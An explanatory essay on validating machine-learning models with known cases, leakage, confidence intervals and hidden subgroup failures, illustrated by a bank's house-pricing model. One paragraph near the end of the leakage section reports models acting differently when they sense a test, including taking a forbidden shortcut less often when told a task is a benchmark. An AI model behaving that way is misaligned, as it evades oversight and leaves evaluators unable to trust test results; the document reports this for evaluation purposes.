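# Testing a machine-learning model on known cases before trusting it on unknown ones

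## What it means to question a model before relying on it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a rule learned from examples rather than written by hand. Its developers collect a large set of examples, called the training data, and a learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those examples well. A model might turn a chest X-ray into a diagnosis, weather measurements into an estimate of tomorrow's temperature, or a chatbot user's question into a paragraph of text. Researchers call such an output a prediction even when it concerns the past or the present, such as an estimate of what a house is worth today.

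Anyone who wants to act on a model's prediction has to decide whether to believe it, and reading the program seldom helps. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do. People therefore question models from the outside, by giving them inputs and drawing conclusions from the outputs. This questioning has two stages. The tester first uses known cases, which are inputs for which the tester already has a trustworthy answer, called the reference answer, to compare with the model's. The tester then moves on to open cases, for which no answer is available at the time of asking.

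### A model that prices houses

Suppose a small bank lends to home buyers in one county and wants a quick estimate of what each house is worth. It uses software that lenders call an automated valuation model, which takes a description of a house (address, floor area, lot size, number of bedrooms, year of construction) and returns a price.

The bank also has records of several hundred houses that sold in the county last year and were not used to train the model. These are its known cases, and the sale prices are the reference answers. A staff member enters each house's description without the price, then compares the model's estimate with what the buyer paid. If the model returns $315,000 for a house that sold for $300,000, the error is 15,000 / 300,000, or 5%. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines* recommend essentially the same test, in which a lender compares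 a model's results with actual sales before the model has access to the sales information. FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, a US rule in force since October 1, 2025, requires random sample testing by institutions that use such models in certain mortgage decisions.

A sale price is a good but imperfect reference answer. A parent may sell a home to a child for half of what a stranger would pay. The property website Zillow, which publishes estimates for 116 million American homes, aims to predict what a home would sell for at full value outside the family. It excludes resales of foreclosed homes from its data because they usually sell at a steep discount.

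The open cases are the houses the bank has to decide about. Most are ordinary homes that have not sold yet, but a few are unusual, such as the county's only converted water mill with an orchard. "Open" describes what the tester currently knows, so a house's status can change. Some of the ordinary homes will become known cases when they sell next month, though the mill may not sell for thirty years.

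Zillow's published figures show what the first stage can yield. In July 2025, half of its estimates for homes on the market fell within 1.83% of the eventual sale price, compared with 7.01% for homes off the market. About 95% of the on-market estimates came within 10% of the price, against about 63% of the off-market ones. Zillow's explanation is that a listing contains strong clues to what the home will sell for. The model's accuracy therefore depends on whether a home is listed, and a bank that applied the on-market figure to unlisted homes would badly overrate the estimates.

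### What each stage is for

The first stage measures accuracy. Because every known case has a reference answer, the tester can count the errors, measure their size and see where they cluster. Mistakes at this stage also do little harm, because nobody has yet used them to make a decision, such as whether to lend money. For the same reasons, a laboratory tests a new scale on standard weights before using it.

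In the second stage, the bank examines how the model behaves where nobody can measure its accuracy directly. The bank cannot compute an error for the water mill, but it can check whether the estimate rises when the description gains a bathroom, whether it jumps wildly when the lot grows by one square metre, and whether it is so low that the orchard land alone would be worth more. An absurd response is good evidence of a fault, but a sensible response is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because a model can react sensibly to every change and still be $200,000 too high throughout.

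The two stages are connected by an inference from checked cases to an unchecked one. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced structures for more than 200 million of them, and a high fraction of the predictions that biologists have compared with data have turned out highly accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies us in believing the model's next prediction, or at least in taking it for an excellent approximation. The argument, which most people would accept, depends on the next protein being more or less like the earlier ones, and the bank could not make the same argument for its mill.

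### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Trust is the belief that a model will perform well, while reliance is acting on its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on people who take advice from AI systems. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record, and they point out that a person may have to use a system they have little faith in. For example, a loan officer may doubt a pricing model but have to use it because their employer has already bought it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task significantly affect how much people rely on an AI system, but not how much they trust it.

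Calibrated reliance means using a model's output where it tends to be right and setting it aside where it tends to be wrong. The idea grew out of research on industrial automation. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), that research aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their machines, and researchers counted trust as warranted only when the machine's trustworthiness caused it. By that standard, an officer who trusts the pricing model because of the vendor's polished presentation does so without warrant, even if the model is excellent.

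People can over-rely on a model by accepting incorrect output or under-rely on it by rejecting correct output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies this idea to lawyers who use AI, measures reliance with two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary. Suppose a model prices 100 houses for a bank, 90 of them acceptably and 10 badly. An officer who accepts every estimate scores 90 out of 90 on the first rate and 0 out of 10 on the second. A colleague who sends every house to a human appraiser catches all 10 bad estimates but also rejects the 90 good ones, so the bank gains nothing from the model. A third officer, who has learnt from last year's sales that nearly all the bad estimates concern old farmhouses, can do well on both rates by sending only old farmhouses to the appraiser.

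The third officer's advantage is knowing where the model fails. Questioning a model should provide that knowledge, which a general warning to be careful does not. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, lowering people's trust may leave their decisions no better calibrated and can drive them to avoid the system altogether. The first officer would then behave like the second.

Researchers tend to define appropriate reliance output by output, as accepting each correct answer and rejecting each incorrect one. Scoring people this way requires an answer key, which an experimenter can have but the loan officer with an unsold house does not. The officer can only know what kind of house it is and how the model has done on that kind before. When the answer is unknown, then, the most anyone can judge is whether the model tends to be right on similar cases.

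### How people check without being taught

Users of AI tools arrive at parts of this procedure on their own. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed 15 researchers who thought aloud while working through five tasks in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Participants first explored a topic from a starting paper, using an AI tool of their choice. They then used Research Rabbit, which finds papers by following citations, to pick two to four lines of research and outline a possible literature review. Third, they pursued one of those lines with Elicit, which searches collections of papers and summarizes them. Fourth, they assessed AI-written summaries or outlines and improved them where necessary. Finally, they discussed how the tools might fit into their own projects.

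Eleven of the 15 never developed stable trust and had to keep rebuilding it by checking. A doctoral student in neuroscience remembered telling ChatGPT that a citation it had just supplied did not exist, and also complained of citations that were surely real but unrelated to the subject.

Participants often judged what they saw against knowledge from their own field. One doctoral student judged a set of plots by the number of data points and the error bars (the marks that show how uncertain each point is), and by comparing them with plots from earlier projects. Another, in climate science, compared the tool's claims with established facts and asked for the reasoning behind them, describing this as "trying to build the trust here". Comparing claims with established facts is a check on known cases in the full sense. The first student's check was looser, because those particular plots had no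 known correct answer and the student had to rely on experience of what sound plots look like.

The sample was small, with fifteen people, eleven of them doctoral students. Some of the checking was also prompted, since the fourth task was to assess AI output and a questionnaire beforehand had asked which research tasks participants would not trust a language model to perform. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that speaking one's judgments aloud may alter them. The largest gap is that nobody measured whether the resulting trust was warranted, since a participant could verify three facts, feel reassured, and still be wrong about a fourth.

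Accounts of ordinary work avoid the artificial setting, though they depend on memory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts in which researchers described one occasion when an AI tool wrote or repaired code for them, and how they decided the result was acceptable. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher ran the code, though code can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an independent result, such as a published figure or a dataset with a known answer. The true share who made such a comparison may be higher, because people report what they think is worth mentioning, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

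The few respondents who did use known answers sometimes made their own. One built two mock data files, small enough to work out the right answer easily, and ran the code on them. Another first tried the code on a much smaller dataset whose statistical result was already known. Either check takes minutes. Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. This ought to worry anyone who relies on a feeling of having checked.

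Even people who do compare answers may compare them with the wrong thing. Doctors in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* gained confidence in a chest X-ray program when its output agreed with their own reading or with a radiologist's report. A participant in *DeTAILS* (2025), a study of an AI tool for analysing texts, was pleased that the output "verifies what I'm thinking". A specialist's report can serve as a reference answer, but the user's own opinion is a poorer one because the user and the program can make the same mistake, and their agreement then raises confidence in it. One of the doctors asked, "what's the gold standard we are comparing against?"

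The choice of test cases can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked claims in data-driven articles with manual tools and an automatic AI checker, and 12 of the 22 participants said their trust grew when the two agreed and fell when they did not. The AI checker's verdicts almost always matched the researchers' on claims that the data supported, but never on the one claim that the data could neither prove nor disprove. A user who had tested it only on well-supported claims would have had good reason to trust it and no warning that it might misjudge a claim the data could not settle.

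People are right to check models, but they do it unevenly. To do better, the bank has to answer several questions before it lends on the model's estimates. Which of last year's sales should it test, and how can it be sure that the model was not trained on them? How many sales does it need before a low error rate means much? If the model does well on three-bedroom houses in town, how far does that result apply to a farmhouse or the mill, given that people readily extend a success to cases the test never covered? What can the staff learn from the model's estimates for houses that have no price? Finally, for which houses should the loan officer use the estimate, and for which should they call an appraiser?

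## Choosing the known cases and keeping them unseen

The bank should choose which of last year's sales to use based on what it wants to learn. It can use a test set, meaning a collection of known cases for trying out a model, to measure how often the model errs in ordinary business or to look for errors. A test set that works well for one purpose tends to work badly for the other. For either purpose, the bank needs reliable reference answers and needs to know that the developer did not train the model on the same houses.

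### Where reference answers come from

Past outcomes are usually the best source of known cases, because nobody had to guess them. A bank has house sale prices, and a weather office has yesterday's temperatures. But outcomes exist only for some cases. There is no sale price for a house withdrawn because no buyer came near the asking price, and such houses differ from those that sold. A lender testing a model of loan default has a worse version of this problem, since it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

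Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. An appraiser could value the water mill tomorrow, but the reference answer would then be an opinion, and two appraisers may differ by more than the error the bank is trying to measure. For some tasks, a person's judgement is the only standard. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, studied programs that sort messages by topic. Their title means that only you can say whether your own email is in the right folder.

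Some known answers can be calculated from theory. The researcher who tested AI-written code on two small mock data files could work out the right result from how the files were made. Such answers are as certain as the reasoning behind them. However, invented cases are cleaner than real ones, and code that handles a tidy file of ten rows may fail on a real file with missing entries.

The last source is experiment, in which someone changes one thing and measures the effect. To find out whether a leaflet changes opinions about a tax, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen half of a group and then compare the two halves' opinions. This is expensive, and the measured difference is only an estimate. With a few hundred people in each half, chance alone can move it by several points, so a model's prediction that differs from the measured result may be closer to the truth.

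### Checking the answers themselves

Errors in the reference answers can distort a model's score. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 95. A worse model that reproduces the same mistakes, perhaps because its training data came from the same source, can score 100.

Checking a random sample of all the cases for wrong reference answers is fairer than rechecking only those where the model disagrees with the reference answer. The person checking should not see the model's output. Rechecking only the disagreements biases the result in the model's favor, because every correction turns a recorded error into a success, while cases where the model and the reference answer are wrong together still count as successes. The bank might pick forty sales at random and look each one up in the county's records to find family transfers, foreclosures and typing errors. Where the answers are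 opinions, a second expert should judge some of the cases independently. How often the two experts disagree shows roughly how small a difference the test can detect.

People who grade a model's output also make mistakes, and some of their judgments are less reliable than others. Groce and colleagues asked 48 people to mark a program's topic labels as right or wrong, then compared the marks with an answer key. Firm approvals matched the key 94% of the time, firm rejections 77%, and hesitant "maybe wrong" marks 43%. Pilot interviews suggested that the last figure was low partly because people used "maybe wrong" as a reminder to come back later. The key was also imperfect, because it recorded the discussion group where each message was originally posted, and people sometimes post in the wrong group. A tester should therefore check a list of a model's failures before reporting them to the vendor.

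### Easy cases, hard cases and the cases that matter

Typical examples, such as a three-bedroom house on an ordinary street, tend to reveal few of a model's faults because even a poor model gets them right. Many people would start with such examples, a habit Groce and colleagues simulated by choosing the messages closest to the average of each topic. These messages usually revealed no more faults than randomly chosen ones did, and sometimes significantly fewer.

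A test set of only typical cases will overstate the model's accuracy, and one of only strange cases will understate it. The bank can sort its sales into groups it expects to differ in difficulty (new houses in town, old houses in town, farmhouses, houses with recent extensions) and draw test cases from each. It should report the results by group. Its expectations about difficulty may be wrong, because a house that is hard for an appraiser to value may be easy for the model, or vice versa.

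A model's overall error rate depends on the mixture of cases it is tested on. Suppose the model badly misprices 4% of town houses and 20% of farmhouses. If farmhouses made up 5% of last year's sales, a random sample of those sales would show about 4.8% bad estimates. But if the bank specialises in rural lending and 30% of its applications concern farmhouses, the rate on those applications would be 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 20%, or 8.8%, nearly twice as high. To avoid underestimating the rate, the bank can draw known cases in the same proportions as its applications, or measure each group separately and weight the results by those proportions.

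Weighting works only for recorded differences. If the records do not show which houses flood, weighting cannot correct for having too few of them in the test. It also cannot help with kinds of house that never appear among the sales, such as the mill.

### Adding controls

A control case is one whose required response is certain in advance, even if the exact right answer is unknown. Control cases help detect failures of the test itself, both in laboratory work and in testing a model.

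A positive control is a change to the input that must change a sound model's output. The bank could copy the description of a sold house and double only the floor area. Nobody knows exactly what the larger house would sell for, but an estimate that doesn't change suggests that the software isn't using the field, or that a staff member has mapped "floor area" to the wrong column. A negative control is a change that must not affect the output, such as a different internal file number at the bank.

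A researcher can build controls in the same way for a model meant to predict experiments. If both halves of an imaginary group read the same leaflet, the model should predict no difference between them. If it regularly predicts a sizeable effect, something other than the leaflet is producing it. For a positive control, the researcher could use a result that laboratories have reproduced many times, though famous results have a drawback discussed below.

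It also helps to run a crude rule through the same test, such as multiplying each house's floor area by the county's average price per square metre. If the rule scores almost as well as the software, either the software adds little or the chosen houses are too alike to tell a good model from a bad one.

The tester should write down the required responses before running the controls, because afterwards it is too easy to think of a reason why the file number might have mattered. Controls need no new sale prices, so they take little effort and can also be used later on open cases. However, a model can pass them and still predict prices inaccurately.

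### What to check first when time is short

All this assumes the tester has a few days. Someone with ten minutes has to choose which cases to check, and some of the most direct evidence on how to choose comes from work on message-sorting programs done well before chatbots were common. These programs are classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, by Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, described a system called WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning") that showed users the classifier's labels, highlighted the ones most worth checking, and tracked how much each user had tested. Groce and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later set out the methods formally and tested them more widely.

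They compared three ways of deciding what to highlight:

- **Low confidence.** The classifier computes a probability for each topic. The user first checks the messages for which even the most probable topic has a low probability.
- **Unlike the training data.** The system compares the words in each message with those in the training messages, and puts the least similar first.
- **Missing useful words.** The system lists the 20 words that help most in telling topics apart, and puts messages containing the fewest of them first.

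The team first tested the three methods without human participants, on newsgroup posts, Reuters news stories and one Enron employee's email, using two standard kinds of classifier. Each method picked between 5 and 25 cases. All three found significantly more failures than random choice did, and selecting low-confidence cases worked best in five of the six combinations of data and classifier. That method's most striking result was on a news classifier that mislabelled only 3.5% of stories, where 63% of the cases it selected were failures.

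Testers can find a classifier's faults by picking suspicious cases, but to measure how common those faults are, they need a random sample of the relevant cases, or one weighted to match them. Anyone who mistook the 63% for the classifier's error rate would reject an excellent program.

Checking the messages the classifier is least confident about misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Groce and colleagues call these surprise failures, and they are dangerous because the output gives the user no sign of them. Checking messages unlike the training data was usually better at finding these failures, and often found them at a higher rate than random choice.

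The team then ran a study with 48 participants from a university, none of whom was majoring in computer science. The team trained a classifier on 120 messages about cars, motorcycles, computers and religion, and it labelled about 85% of new messages correctly. Each participant used four versions of the system for ten minutes each. Three versions used one selection method each, and the fourth gave no guidance, so participants looked wherever they liked. Each version came with a different set of 200 messages, of which the classifier had mislabelled about 30.

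| Version | Mistakes found, out of about 30 | Helpfulness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Unlike the training data | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Missing useful words | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| No guidance | 6.5 | 2.9 |

At best, guidance nearly doubled the number of mistakes people found. People who tested more also found more mistakes when they had guidance, but the team found no evidence of that link without it. Even with the best method, participants missed about 18 of the 30 mistakes.

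One message shows how the methods complement each other. In it, someone asked about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. The message belonged under religion, but the classifier labelled it "computers" with high confidence. Of the 23 participants who had this message in the version that looked for missing useful words, 19 caught the error, compared with 9 of the 24 who had it in the version that looked for low confidence.

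When a user marked a label right or wrong, the system also gave the same mark to very similar messages with the same predicted topic. An average of 55 actions in ten minutes thus covered 117 of the 200 messages, and the same judgements covered 623 of 1,448 messages when the team applied them to a larger collection. Groce and colleagues report that the automatic approvals agreed with the answer key 92% of the time, but approving every message would have agreed about 85% of the time. The automatic rejections agreed only 19% of the time, compared with about 15% for rejecting every message. A user's approval was therefore modest evidence that similar messages were labelled correctly, and a rejection was hardly any evidence that they were labelled wrongly.

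For someone with little time to check, these results suggest starting with the cases where the model reports the least confidence, then moving to those that look unlike anything it was built for and those with little information. The check should also include a few confident, ordinary-looking answers picked at random, since the other choices can miss errors there. A loan officer might begin with estimates that have a wide price range, then check the farmhouses, and then the listings with half the fields blank. Sorting newsgroup posts is very different from most current uses of AI, and the methods depend on information that many users cannot see. Someone who types a question into a chatbot usually gets no probability and has no access to the training data. Asking the same question several times and looking for answers that disagree is a rough substitute for the probability, though a model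 can repeat the same error every time.

### How leakage inflates a score

Everything so far assumes that the model has to work out its answers. Leakage breaks that assumption, usually without anyone intending it. Somebody publishes a set of cases with their answers, as a county does with property sales. A developer then collects a large dataset that includes them, and training fits the model to those cases. Later a tester, who may never have seen the training data, picks the same cases because they are convenient and their answers are reliable. The model returns the answers it was fitted to, and the tester records a success. That success may not carry over to unknown cases, because there were no answers to fit the model to.

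The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Say the bank tests 200 sales, 80 of which were in the training data. The model prices all 80 of those acceptably, and 84 of the other 120. Its score is 164 out of 200, or 82%. On houses it had not met before it managed 84 out of 120, or 70%, and that is the figure the bank needs. In general,

measured score = (share leaked × score on leaked cases) + (share unseen × score on unseen cases).

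The bank can observe only the left-hand side. To separate the two parts, it has to know which cases leaked, but vendors seldom publish a full list of their training data.

Leakage has less obvious forms. The same house may have sold twice, so removing the 2025 sale from the training data still leaves the 2024 sale. The training data may also include a report that discusses a result without reproducing the dataset. Testers can cause a version of the problem too. If the bank tries twenty settings of the software on the same sales and keeps the best, part of that setting's score is luck on those particular houses. The bank should set some sales aside and not use them until the choice is final.

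As a simple rule, a strong clue is fair rather than leakage if it would also be available for an open case when the model makes its prediction. For example, the listing details that make Zillow's estimates more accurate are fair to use if the bank will use the model on listed homes.

There are three main ways to get cases the model has not seen, and each has a weak point. The first is to use unpublished cases from private records, and the bank's own files may hold some. These stay unseen only as long as nobody releases them, and a tester who sends them to an outside company's model should find out whether the company keeps inputs for training. The second is to use cases dated after training ended. These were not in the original training run, but a later update may have included them, and a model that can search the web can look up recent answers. For house prices, the safest version is to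 record the model's estimate before the sale closes and wait for the actual price. The third is to change a number or a name in a familiar case to make a memorised answer wrong. Not every change does this, so the tester must work out the reference answer again.

### An example: predicting the results of experiments

Language models are trained on much of what people have published in order to produce more text, so they offer a good example of leakage. Social scientists have been asking whether such a model can predict the result of an experiment on people. If it could, researchers might try fifty versions of a leaflet on the model and pay to test only the best five on people. The known cases are finished experiments, and the reference answer is the treatment effect, the average difference that the leaflet made.

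*Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* argues that the training data should contain nothing from the experiment being replicated, because the model may otherwise simply repeat the earlier results. It concedes that this is hard to enforce when somebody else has trained the model on an enormous amount of text. Famous results are therefore a poor choice for measuring accuracy, even though they are the natural choice for a positive control, because they are likely to be in the training data.

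To avoid testing a model on cases it had already seen, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used unpublished ones in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. Hewitt and colleagues then had the language model GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each experiment's materials. They used the difference between the simulated answers under two conditions as the predicted treatment effect.

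Across all the effects, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 means no such relationship. The predictions equalled or beat those of the human forecasters. The team then looked separately at unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. Hewitt and colleagues report that accuracy remained high on these studies, whereas it should have dropped sharply if GPT-4 had mainly been reproducing published findings.

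This is good evidence that memorised results do not explain most of the model's success. It is weaker evidence about how much leakage there was, because published and unpublished experiments may differ in other ways. If the unpublished ones happened to be easier to predict, that could hide an advantage the model gained from leakage on the published ones.

A revised version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It confirmed the strong correlation, including for studies not publicly available by the model's training cutoff, but found that the predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects. The two findings are compatible. If three leaflets shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the truth. That model would help a researcher choose the best leaflet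 but mislead one deciding whether any leaflet was worth printing. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Evidently, testing one version of a model is a poor way to judge another, even one from the same company.

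In several studies, models did worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a leaflet persuades young people but annoys their parents. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, with distorted effect sizes. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of this research, describes another set of replications, by Yeykelis and colleagues, that recovered 76% of the main effects and 27% of the interactions. Main effects are the typical cases in this field, and a test made up only of them would have missed the problem.

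In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of experiments run in everyday settings, such as workplaces and markets, rather than in surveys. Their accuracy was about 78% across 276 experiments, with weaker results on complex social issues. This percentage cannot be directly compared with a correlation of 0.85, because the two measure different things.

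*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) objects to the whole approach in its title. Simulated answers can have a believable average and spread but still get the difference between the group that saw the leaflet and the group that did not wrong, which is the only thing the experiment was meant to measure. The answers are not always realistic, either. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* judges simulated participants unreliable as replacements for people, and mainly studies ways to use a model's predictions alongside human data instead. Using the two together seems sensible given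 the evidence so far, because the human data keep providing new known cases.

Where unpublished cases are scarce, researchers can try altered ones. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested predictions for 125 countries, with figures about each country included in the prompt. It added three checks for memorisation and another in which the researchers changed those figures. If a model has memorised the answer for Norway, changing Norway's figures should make little difference to its prediction, whereas a prediction based on the figures should change. These checks were not in the registered design, and the researchers label them exploratory. They also had to run one late test on a newer model because the company had withdrawn the original, which is a practical reason to do such checks early.

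Even unseen cases can mislead if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. The AI company Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Models can behave better or worse in tests than in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. In a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, and the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For such models, a test score is weaker evidence about ordinary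 use, and the most useful known cases are those that look like ordinary work.

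## How many known cases are enough

Suppose the bank picks 100 of last year's sales at random and confirms that the developer did not train the model on them. It counts an estimate as right if it is within 10% of the sale price, and the model gets 95 right. The bank wants to know how often the model will be wrong on other similar houses, but a different 100 sales would probably have produced a slightly different score.

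### From a score to an error rate

Statisticians usually handle this with the binomial model, the mathematics that also describes repeated tosses of a biased coin. It assumes that the software has a fixed error rate p on houses of this kind, and that each tested house is a separate draw with the same probability p of a wrong estimate. The chance of exactly k wrong estimates among n houses is then

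P(k wrong) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When k is 0, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean result. If a fault causes bad estimates for 5% of houses, the chance that 20 random checks all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%.

Running the same calculation backwards gives an upper limit on the error rate when a test finds no errors. Suppose the bank tests 30 sales and finds none. If the true error rate were 9.5%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. A higher rate would make it less likely, so 9.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which here gives 10%. Software that misprices almost one house in ten could therefore still get all 30 right, and lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 houses without an error.

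When the model gets some of the known cases wrong, its measured accuracy needs a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The formula in most introductory textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of estimates that were right and n is the number of cases tested. For 95 right out of 100, it gives 90.7% to 99.3%.

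That formula works badly on small tests. If the model gets 30 out of 30, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which would mean that 30 houses had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of language models with known true accuracies. With 100 questions per test, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

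[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For the bank's 95 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 98%. The same score on other numbers of sales gives:

| Sales tested | Estimates within 10% | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 400 | 380 | 92% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% |

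Halving the width takes roughly four times as many sales, so precision gets expensive quickly.

All these figures assume that the tested houses are independent and representative of the houses the bank cares about. If the 100 sales are ten blocks of ten near-identical flats, and the model gets each block entirely right or entirely wrong, the bank has closer to 10 independent cases than 100. Language model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such tests, the only method that achieved its stated accuracy at every sample size was one that took the grouping into account. An interval also accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for wrong reference answers or for open cases of a different kind from the ones tested.

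### Weak groups behind a good average

Now suppose the bank tests the model on 400 sales and it gets 380 right, again 95%. Of the 400 houses, 380 are in town and 20 are farmhouses. The model got 366 of the town houses right (96%) but only 14 of the farmhouses (70%). Farmhouses are only 5% of the sample, so their poor result barely lowers the overall accuracy.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The overall score was 0.87. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a visible chest drain, the usual treatment. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and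 0.77 on the ones without a drain, where the patients are untreated and their lives may depend on the diagnosis.

To judge a group separately, the bank needs about as many cases from that group as if it were the only one. For a margin of error w on either side of the score, the approximate number is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

where p is the accuracy the bank expects. If it has no idea what to expect, it can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest answer: 96 cases for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for a margin of 5. An expected accuracy of 90% needs 138 cases for a margin of 5 points. The bank's 20 farmhouses fall well short, and the Wilson interval for 14 out of 20 runs from 48% to 85%. If farmhouses are 5% of sales, a random sample would have to include about 2,000 houses to contain 100 of them. It is cheaper to pick out the farmhouses deliberately and weight the results afterwards.

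Published test sets often have too few cases from some groups to measure a model's accuracy for them. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) checked a model that grades the narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound scans. For white patients, with 100 or more scans in each of three test sets, the model's average accuracy had a 95% interval of 63% to 84%. For Black patients, with four or five scans in each set, the interval was 0% to 100%, so the test gave no information about how accurate the model was for them.

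Choosing which groups to examine is harder, and there is some disagreement about it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which deals with simulated survey respondents, recommends defining the groups before the test, based on the decision rather than the data. It also warns that thirty human respondents in a group are too few for a strong claim either way. However, a model's weak spots may not match any recorded category.

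Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to sort 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups by computed similarity. The model they were testing, which detects enlarged hearts, was 87% accurate overall. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex, race and other illnesses, but was only 61% in the worst of the algorithm's groups. In that group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Part of the spread in accuracy arose because enlarged hearts were much more common in some groups than in others, but the groups also differed on measures that do not depend on how common enlarged hearts are.

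Searching like this is worthwhile, but some of what it finds may be due to chance. With 20 separate groups and a 95% interval for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the truth. Narrower groups make the problem worse, because a group such as "farmhouses built before 1900 near a river" may contain only three sales. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply as groups narrowed, and that the usual significance calculations became unreliable in very small groups. The bank can reasonably name in advance the groups it already worries about, search for others, and check anything the search finds on fresh sales.

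### Setting the pass mark

How accurate the model has to be depends on what an error costs. Suppose a human appraisal costs the bank $500, and a bad estimate costs it $10,000 on average in loans that turn out to be too large or customers it wrongly turns away. Ignoring the software's own price and the appraiser's mistakes, the model saves money as long as

error rate × $10,000 < $500

which means an error rate below 5%. If estimates that are too high cost far more than estimates that are too low, the bank should set a separate limit for each. It should also write the limits down before testing anything. Somebody who has already seen a score of 93% can easily find reasons why 93% is enough. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, similarly want studies of diagnostic tests to be designed around clear hypotheses.

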